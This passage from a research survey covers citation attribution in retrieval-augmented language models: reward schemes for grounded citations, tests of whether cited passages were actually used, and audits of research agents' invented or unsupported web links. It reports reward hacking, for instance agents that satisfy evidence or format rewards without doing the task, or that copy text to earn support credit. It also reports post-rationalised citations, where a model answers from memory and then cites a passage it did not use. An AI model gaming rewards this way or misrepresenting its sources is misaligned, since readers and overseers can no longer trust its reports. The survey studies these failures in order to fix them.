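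The researchers addressed this with length balancing. If the rejected answer cites fewer sentences than the preferred one, the procedure adds random nearby sentences to its citations, and if it cites more, the procedure removes some. Both answers then cite the same number of sentences, so the model can tell them apart only by which sentences they cite. The 71.5 in the table above comes from training with this correction.

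Length balancing reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With 8,000 training pairs instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. The researchers attribute this to the fixed training data, which no longer resembles the model's output after long training. The score kept improving when they trained in three rounds of 2,000 pairs, using new answers from the latest model each time.

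Rewards for support also favour copied text, as AGREE's grounding score does. Huang and colleagues noticed that their model took more wording from the passages after training. The extra copying did not make its answers reliable. In 30 answers that they checked by hand, 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, and most of the rest were redundant citations. These percentages are rough, since they fit a total of 19 errors. None of the three rewards discourages copying, because a copied sentence can also contain the key facts.

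The correctness reward does protect against leaving content out. Huang and colleagues tested its effect by training separate models on each dataset with some of the rewards removed:

| Rewards | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
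| citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |
| correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |

A model rewarded only for citations lost little correctness on ASQA and ELI5, but it lost more than a quarter of its correctness on QAMPARI, where each listed item is a separate claim that may lack support. When rewarded only for correctness, the model wrote longer answers to include more key facts, and its citations got worse.

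On ExpertQA, the model also wrote fewer sentences per answer after all the training, 2.9 instead of 3.4 before the rewards. Its total for 2,169 questions fell from 7,293 sentences to 6,256. It may have made fewer claims or combined them into longer sentences. The share of its claims that were factually correct stayed at about 84%, so the better-supported answers were not noticeably more accurate.

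### Rewarding search agents for using what they find

An agent that searches over several rounds can also misuse its evidence before it writes the answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in Search-R1, which was originally trained only on whether its final answer was right. Their method, VERITAS, also rewards the agent when its written reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text, and when its final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. VERITAS doesn't reward citations because these agents give short answers without any.

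In its full form, the reward is

*R* = 1.0 · (correct answer) + 0.05 · (use of retrieved text) + 0.02 · (answer in reasoning)

A simple text match checks the last term. For the middle term, Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 27,000 examples from Search-R1's runs. They used most of them to train a 14-billion-parameter model that needs little enough compute to use during training. Its judgments matched one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 test examples.

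During the first pass through the data, the agent earned rewards only for correct answers. The weights on the new rewards then rose gradually over half a pass. The table gives average percentages over seven question-answering datasets. The VERITAS rows show the most accurate version, which adds only the reward for using retrieved text.

| Training | Correct answers | Use of retrieved text | Answer in reasoning |
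|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| VERITAS, phased in | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| VERITAS, from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 | – |

Zhou and colleagues describe the last row as reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to satisfy the reward at the expense of the task. The evidence for this is modest, because accuracy without phasing was 1.4 points lower than with it, but no lower than Search-R1's. Phasing also removed much of the gain in the use of evidence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, the score for using retrieved text was 35.4 with phasing, 59.5 without it and 34.9 for Search-R1.

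It is also unclear how much of the gain in using evidence is real, because the same 14-billion-parameter model gave the rewards and the scores. The improvement in accuracy doesn't have this problem, and although it is small, three repeat runs gave similar accuracies (44.2% to 44.6%).

The row for the format reward shows a clearer failure. This version of Search-R1 was also rewarded for formatting its output correctly, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Accuracy alone didn't reveal the failure, which the researchers found by reading the model's runs. It often went straight from one search to the next without discussing the results, and it tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

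### Rubrics built from evidence

Agents that write long reports need a different reward, because these reports have no single correct answer to match. Developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. A rubric can also penalise omissions, since a report that leaves out the content required by a criterion gets no points for that criterion. This works only if the rubric includes the right content, and in most pipelines a language model predicts that content from the query.

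In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) build the rubric from evidence and then write the query. A language model starts with a broad topic, retrieves documents about it and splits it into narrower questions, each with its own documents. It repeats this up to three levels deep. A topic such as rural railways might lead to a question about why they closed, and then one about when quarries began to use lorries. The resulting tree averages about 54 questions. The model then selects some of the narrowest ones, turns them into criteria and combines them into a single research query. Each factual criterion comes with the passages that support it, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge.

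This produced 9,064 queries from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, with about seven criteria each. Zhu and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B with this reward:

*R* = 0.5 · rubric + 0.2 · format + 0.2 · citations + 0.1 · searches

The search term stops rising after six tool calls, which removes any incentive to search endlessly. The citation term has two parts:

citations = 0.6 · (average F1 of the claims) + 0.4 · (citation format)

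A judge model scores each cited claim for recall (1 if the citation fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does, 0 if it doesn't) and precision (1 if the citation is relevant, 0 if it isn't). An uncited claim scores 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. The format part of the reward checks that citations refer to documents the agent retrieved, and adds a small bonus for spreading them through the text and for citing up to six different sources.

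The quality of support therefore determines only 12% of the total reward (0.2 × 0.6). A model can also raise the average without improving any claim, by adding sentences that need no citation, such as transitions. A report with four supported claims and two unsupported ones averages 0.67, and adding four such sentences raises this to 0.80.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learned the format from 200 reports and searches by GPT-5.1. The table gives citation scores from AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a test of scientific questions, and an overall average across that test and two others:

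| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| after 200 examples | 83.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 | 68.3 |

Imitating 200 good examples produced most of the improvement in citations, and training with rewards then added 8 points of precision and 11 of recall. Zhu and colleagues varied only the rubrics in their ablations, so we can't tell how much of the later gain came from the citation reward.

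The final average is about the same as the 68.2 scored by DR Tulu, an open model of the same size, but the reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours instead of 9,700. Part of that reduction comes from searching a local corpus during training. The model also wrote about a seventh as many reports during training, a measure that doesn't depend on hardware or search speed.

Two tests suggest that the evidence improved the rubrics. In the first, researchers replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of cases with the rubrics built from evidence, compared with 86.8% with rubrics that a model wrote from the query and a search. In the second, a shorter training run on the same queries reached an overall average of 67.1 with the evidence-based rubrics and 63.3 with the model-written ones from the query and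 a search.

### Rewarding the right source

A reward leaves less room for shortcuts when there is one correct source and a program can check it. For example, *ATTRICITE* trains Qwen3-4B to find a citation that has been hidden from a passage. The model gets a reward of 1 if it finds the paper the passage originally cited, and 0 otherwise. It can't gain by citing more sources, because it must choose exactly one.

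The model works in CiteGuard, an existing environment for finding citations. It can search the Semantic Scholar index, inspect a paper, ask for more context or select a paper, and can take at most five actions. It can select only papers that its searches have returned, so it can't invent a reference. The environment excludes the paper the passage comes from, since that paper's bibliography would reveal the answer.

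Training uses GRPO, the algorithm DeepRubric also uses. The model attempts each passage eight times, and GRPO raises the probability of the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The 350 training passages come from computer science papers published in 2024, and the 299 test passages from 2025 papers.

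| Model | Correct paper found by search | Correct paper selected, once found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| first result of a fixed search | 35.5% | – | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| *ATTRICITE* | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

Overall accuracy is the product of the two preceding columns. The model gained more from searching better than from choosing better among the results, although the reward depended only on the final choice. The improvement carried over to 143 biomedical passages, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. A larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the computer science test without this training, with 72.0% accuracy.

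The researchers did not train a comparison model to imitate successful searches, so the result shows that this training works but not that rewards work better than examples. The model also gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the passage just as well, but gets full reward for choosing the one originally cited, even if that paper doesn't support the passage.

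## Whether a cited passage is the one the model used

A model can write a sentence from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree with it. The citation passes a support test, although the model would have written the same sentence without the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish correct citations, where the passage supports the statement, from faithful ones, which meet three conditions:

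- the passage is one of those the retriever gave the model;
- the passage supports the statement;
- the passage had a causal influence on the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", with two documents. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and cites document 1 because the two agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it knew the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. The first two cases produce the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and its source.

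AGREE's training labels don't distinguish these two cases either, because the entailment model adds citations to finished answers and checks only whether a passage supports each sentence. If one of the five passages in the earlier example had given Robert Wadlow's height, the sentence the base model wrote from memory would have received a citation instead of a flag. The tuned model therefore learns to cite passages that support a sentence, whether or not the base model used them to write it.

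Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after the answer as unfaithful by design. That applies to AGREE's labels, but the tuned model writes its own citations as it answers, and these may or may not be faithful. The retrieval loop makes faithfulness harder to judge, because it searches for text that agrees with a sentence the model has already written. The model may then draw on that text when it writes a new answer.

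### When support is enough

Many readers have no reason to care how a model came to write a sentence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates sources that support an output from sources that contributed to it. A corroborating source remains valid whichever model wrote the sentence. The AIS standard of Rashkin and colleagues works the same way, since the truth of "According to *P*, *s*" doesn't depend on how anyone came to write *s*.

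An encyclopedia entry is good evidence for a reader who wants to check Wadlow's height, whether or not the model used it. People also remember facts first and look up references later. A correct citation is enough if the reader opens the passage and can judge it.

A citation that supports the answer is not enough when readers don't check citations or can't easily do so. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a mistaken answer can do serious harm. Faithfulness, meaning that the model used the passage it cites, also matters when documents change. Suppose a shop's refund period has long been 30 days, and a model has learned this from its training data. Its answers cite the policy page correctly, so the system passes every support test. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, a model that was reading the page will give the new figure,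 but one that was answering from memory may still say 30 days and cite the new page. Nobody could have told from the earlier tests which would happen.

### Planting words in another passage

To find out whether a passage influenced an answer, an experimenter has to change something and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues reason that irrelevant text should not affect a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their planting test has four steps:

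1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in place. In Khan and Bhuyan's later version, described below, the passage it first cited always stays available.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

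If the citation moves, the model was probably matching words instead of tracking where its answer came from.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test with questions from Natural Questions on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give grounded answers. The copied statements were short, two to four tokens on average, such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer, 63% to 70% of the total.

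The 57% figure measures how often the model cited a relevant passage after the experimenters added words to make it look like a better match. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added words leave the rest of the model's processing unchanged. If the model read and used those words in the second run, its new citation could be faithful to that run.

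### A reproduction with search agents

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. They also asked whether reinforcement learning for correct answers makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All four received the same five passages and the same prompt, which required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence.

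In one case, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon. (They always planted the four consecutive words with the most characters.)

#### What the control measures

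The control reruns the model without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

attributable rate = *P*(cites the altered passage | words planted) − *P*(cites it | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. Removing the words restores the original input exactly, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer and the second term is zero. When the researchers instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure this term. Without the planted words, the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

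The control matters most when the altered passage is one that the model already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the base model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases after planting. This isn't evidence of post-rationalisation, because the figure without planting is 100%, since the experimenters chose passages that the answer cited. When only citations for the right sentence count, the rate attributable to planting is 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the particular statement, so this problem doesn't by itself explain their 55%.

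Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those whose planted words did not reappear in the new answer. With nothing planted, the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. Counting only cases where the words reappeared, as Wallat and colleagues did, could raise the base model's rate on Natural Questions from 14% to roughly 23% at most. The remaining gap to 57% must come from other differences, such as the model, the prompt and the planted phrases.

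#### The effect of answer rewards

The table gives the attributable rate for the main version of the test, as a percentage of claims:

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. The study doesn't separate these two differences, so it is unclear which one accounts for RAGTruth's lower rates. The base model's rates are clearly above zero on all four datasets. The 95% interval runs from 10.4% to 17.8% on Natural Questions, and even on RAGTruth it starts at 1.8%.

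None of the agents was detectably better than the base model on any dataset. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8), the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This difference was no longer significant when the planted words went into a passage from another question, or when citations were counted more loosely.

These results rule out a large improvement but not a moderate one. The study would usually have detected a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, the interval for Search-R1 includes an improvement of 6.9 points, which would have halved the base rate. Still, there is little reason to expect an improvement, because the rewards depend on the final answer (and, for R-Search, on search steps), not on citations.

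The experiment also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they do in training. This kept the evidence equal but put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth could come from reinforcement learning or from fine-tuning in general.

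Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more basic objection. The altered passage does contain the planted words, and the model is prompted to answer from the passages. If the model writes "It closed in 1952" and those four words were planted in a passage about the right railway, the passage supports the whole claim. Even the cartoon summary is about the Joker, so the model might have read "Heath Ledger plays the" as part of the same story. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of the moved citations could be explained this way. The test is better evidence that small changes in wording can redirect citations than that one citation in seven is unfaithful in ordinary use.

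### Changing a fact in every passage

Planting tests whether a citation stays the same, but it doesn't test whether the answer came from the passages at all. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test this by finding a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it gives the original, it answered from memory. They discard cases where it gives neither.

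When the passages wrongly gave the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* as 1952, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. The second answer is wrong, but it shows that the model used the passages.

The table gives results for 800 ASQA questions per model. All the models wrote citations from a prompt with two worked examples.

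| Model | Number came from memory | Share cited, when from memory | Share cited, when from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to numbers they remembered about as often as to numbers they had read, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used its sources. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often than smaller ones, but Llama 3.1 8B did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

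The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model. A model should reject an impossible date, so the smaller changes probably give the better estimate. The test is also easy to get wrong. An early version left the original year visible in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

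#### Whether a checker could detect it

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could identify the claims that language models made from memory. Their main entailment model had ROC AUCs of 0.45 to 0.55 across the six language models, no better than guessing, and three others did little better. They argue that such checks must fail because a language model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with its answer.

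That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage. The passages therefore contradicted the remembered claims, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage that contained its number, yet the checker gave them a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims that came from the passages (0.214). The experiment mainly shows that these classifiers fail to detect a changed number.

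Methods that measure a passage's influence did somewhat better. Removing passages, the causal signal behind *SelfCite*'s reward, separated the two kinds of claim only weakly, with an average ROC AUC of 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency. The best approach compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and reached 0.79. But it largely detected what the model could recall. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. None of these methods reliably distinguishes between a model being able to recall a fact and using it in its answer.

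### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", twice each. One run included a document with the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and the other included an unrelated sentence with the same structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

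They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's choice between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. If *L* is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop (the difference between their logits, or raw scores), the effect of a patch is

score = (*L* patched − *L* unrelated document) / (*L* relevant document − *L* unrelated document)

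A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means that it has no effect.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on the name "Uganda". Early layers of the model marked the name in the document and carried this mark to the same name in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a separate process that runs alongside answering.

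Strengthening the components involved in citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. If the model chooses citations by matching names, that would help explain why a planted phrase can attract a citation.

However, this study bears only indirectly on the planting test, because it examined whether a model cites its only document, while the planting test examines which of several passages a model cites. It also covered a single model and did not trace how that model produces its answers, so the two parallel processes remain a hypothesis. In these experiments, the document with the matching name always contained the answer too, so it would be useful to test a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

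### Rewards for faithful citations

A reward for citing passages that support the claim is the same whether the model used the passage or remembered the fact. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty based on the planting test. During reinforcement learning, the system would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, have the model answer again and lower the reward if the citation moved. This requires a second answer but no judge model. They have not trained a model this way. A model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where their test always puts them, so a developer would need to vary the position. The penalty would also have to exclude cases where the planted words make the passage support the claim.

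Passages with changed facts could also be used in training, but rewarding the model for repeating those facts would teach it to trust false passages. It would be safer to penalise the model only when it states a remembered fact and cites a passage that contradicts it. The model could still date *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 from memory if it put the sentence on AGREE's list of unsupported statements. It could also report the passage's date and question it, as Qwen2.5 14B did in about a quarter of its cases. Given passages that dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date, cited the passages and warned that they might contain an error.

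A reward for using the passages could also encourage copying, because a copied sentence almost certainly came from its source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found more copying with a different reward, one for the share of supported sentences. After they trained Qwen3.5-9B with it, the copied share of the model's text on ASQA rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

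Pham and colleagues solve the problem for support by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it and it adds information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, this method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. It only partly solves the problem for faithfulness, because it gives no credit to copied sentences, whose origin is clearest, and doesn't test where the others came from.

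Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal whether a reward for faithfulness had worked. *DR Tulu* (2025) switched off a research agent's citation reward for the second half of a training run, and the agent's average score was 61.2, compared with 60.6 when the reward was left on. But those benchmarks don't test whether the agent used the sources it cited.

### Testing a model tuned like AGREE

None of these studies tested a model tuned on labels like AGREE's. Abbas and colleagues list AGREE among the methods that optimise support, but they tested only prompted models. Command R+ is the closest case because Cohere trained it to give grounded answers, but Wallat and colleagues had no version without that training to compare it with. A direct test would compare Llama 2 13B before and after AGREE's fine-tuning. This need not be expensive, since Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free cloud hardware.

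Fine-tuning might well make a model less likely to cite a passage because of words planted in it. The entailment model behind AGREE's labels was trained partly on similarly worded sentences with different meanings, so the labels should discourage citing a passage merely because it repeats a phrase. That would make the citations more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model relied more on its passages.

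Changing facts in the passages would test that reliance, and the result is hard to predict. AGREE's training answers come from a model that was given the passages, so fine-tuning on them may teach a model to use the passages. But a remembered fact in those answers also gets a citation whenever a passage supports it. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B took 5.4% of numbers from memory when the prompt had no worked examples of cited answers, and 12.6% when it had four. Nobody has shown whether fine-tuning on 4,500 cited answers also increases reliance on memory.

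## Citations in long research reports and how readers use them

AGREE writes a few sentences from five passages, so a reader can check a whole answer in minutes. Research agents read many web pages and write much longer reports. In an August 2025 audit, GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 statements and 18 sources per answer. An agent can't keep every page in context while it writes, so many systems work in stages. One model extracts or summarises material from the pages, another combines the results into notes, and a third turns the notes into a report.

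Each handover can introduce an error. A summary can drop a date, a note can lose its citation, and the report can merge two findings into a conclusion that neither source contains. In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in an agent's notes also distort its later searches. Their agent keeps a separate store of verbatim quotes, each with its web address, and no model rewrites these records before they are stored.

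The citations in a finished report can fail in three ways:

- the address does not exist;
- the page exists but does not support the claim;
- the claim has no citation.

### Addresses that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems of 2024 and 2025. The questions were the 100 research tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), half in English and half in Chinese. An address counted as dead if it returned an error or no response. The researchers then looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They called a dead address stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated, or invented, if it had none. Five of the ten systems show the range:

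| System | Dead addresses | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Long research doesn't seem to cause invented web addresses by itself. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search, but Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the eight models did. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may only cite pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside.

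They also describe their figures for invented web addresses as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. If the archive never copied a real page and that page later disappears, they count its address as invented.

This failure is the easiest to repair, because a program can detect it. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that checks an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% being dead, but both rates are low. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, usually because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened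 a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or merely blocked.

The model has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The tool also checks only that a page exists, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live page that has no information about the claim.

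### Pages that do not support the claim

*DeepResearch Bench* measures citation accuracy, the percentage of citations whose page supports the claim. In 2025, Perplexity's research agent scored 90.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scored 81.4%. Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations each, far more than any other system's.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, got much lower figures for the same two companies. They put 303 questions to nine public systems through scripts that operated the websites. Just over half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model then judged whether each listed source supported each statement. The table gives the results for the research agents in August 2025:

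| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support in any listed source | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 0.2 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 0.2 |

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in its text, ten points lower than in its table. Gemini's answers had only about five citations each, although *DeepResearch Bench* had counted 111 supported ones per report. The questions were different, but such a large gap suggests that the scripts may have captured only part of Gemini's output. Perplexity's results are also hard to believe, because its answers averaged three or four accurate citations but only about 0.2 relevant statements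 with any support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

The judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts in a sample of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The audit is therefore better evidence that systems differ widely than of any one system's exact accuracy.

More recent models still have the problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a research agent on each of 14 models and checked every citation three times. A program tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Seven of the models:

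| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Most of these models give working links to pages on the right topic, but the pages often lack the facts they are cited for. The study describes 130 questions, yet the models' success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the comparison may rest on only 30 questions per model, which is too few for small differences between models to mean much.

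Two features of the scoring probably make the support figures too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. Both this study and *DeepTRACE* also judge each cited page separately. If a report says that the Tarnbeck railway ran for 63 years and cites one page for its opening and another for its closure, both citations count as wrong. ALCE would count both as correct, because it joins the cited passages before judging recall. The stricter rule matters most for research reports, because their purpose is to combine sources.

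#### More searching

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. With a limit of two calls, the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 78.6% of the claims. This fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell more slowly, from 80.0% to 74.4% and then 57.9%. At every limit, the links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

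The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. It suggests that AGREE's result, where extra retrieval improved citations, may not carry over to 150 calls. But the starting figures may be unreliable because a report based on two calls has few citations; 78.6%, for example, is what 11 out of 14 would give. An agent that searches more may also write more claims that combine sources, which this scoring penalises. Scoring the citations of each claim together would show how much of the decline remains.

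### Claims without citations

Citation accuracy, like citation precision, excludes claims that have no citation. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents with a measure that also accounts for missing citations. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8, and Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.0. Both scores were low mainly because the agents rarely tied a claim to a specific source. Yet Smolagents had the best overall scores of the three for factuality, writing and reasoning, so a report can evidently be good and still be almost impossible to check.

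### The stage at which mistakes begin

A low citation score for a finished report gives a developer little idea of what to fix. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced the errors of three open-source systems to the stage where they arose. AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit ranked first to third among open-source entries on *DeepResearch Bench*. In each system, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the chapters.

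The method compares each sentence with the material that its own stage received, which is far less text than all the original web pages. A language model looks for supporting text there and checks the citations. A sentence can have one of four faults. Suppose that the orchestrator of a report on the Tarnbeck railway has notes that cite one page for the closure in 1952 and another for the quarry's switch to lorries in 1946:

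- **Hallucination:** it writes that the line lost half its passengers, which the notes don't mention.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** it repeats a remark from the notes that never had a citation.
- **Uncited output:** it gives the date of closure but drops the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** it writes that the line closed six years after the quarry switched to lorries, and cites only the page about the closure.

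Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts from each stage across 20 research tasks. They also traced every unsupported sentence in the final reports.

| System | Stage | Outputs with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | searcher, verbatim extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
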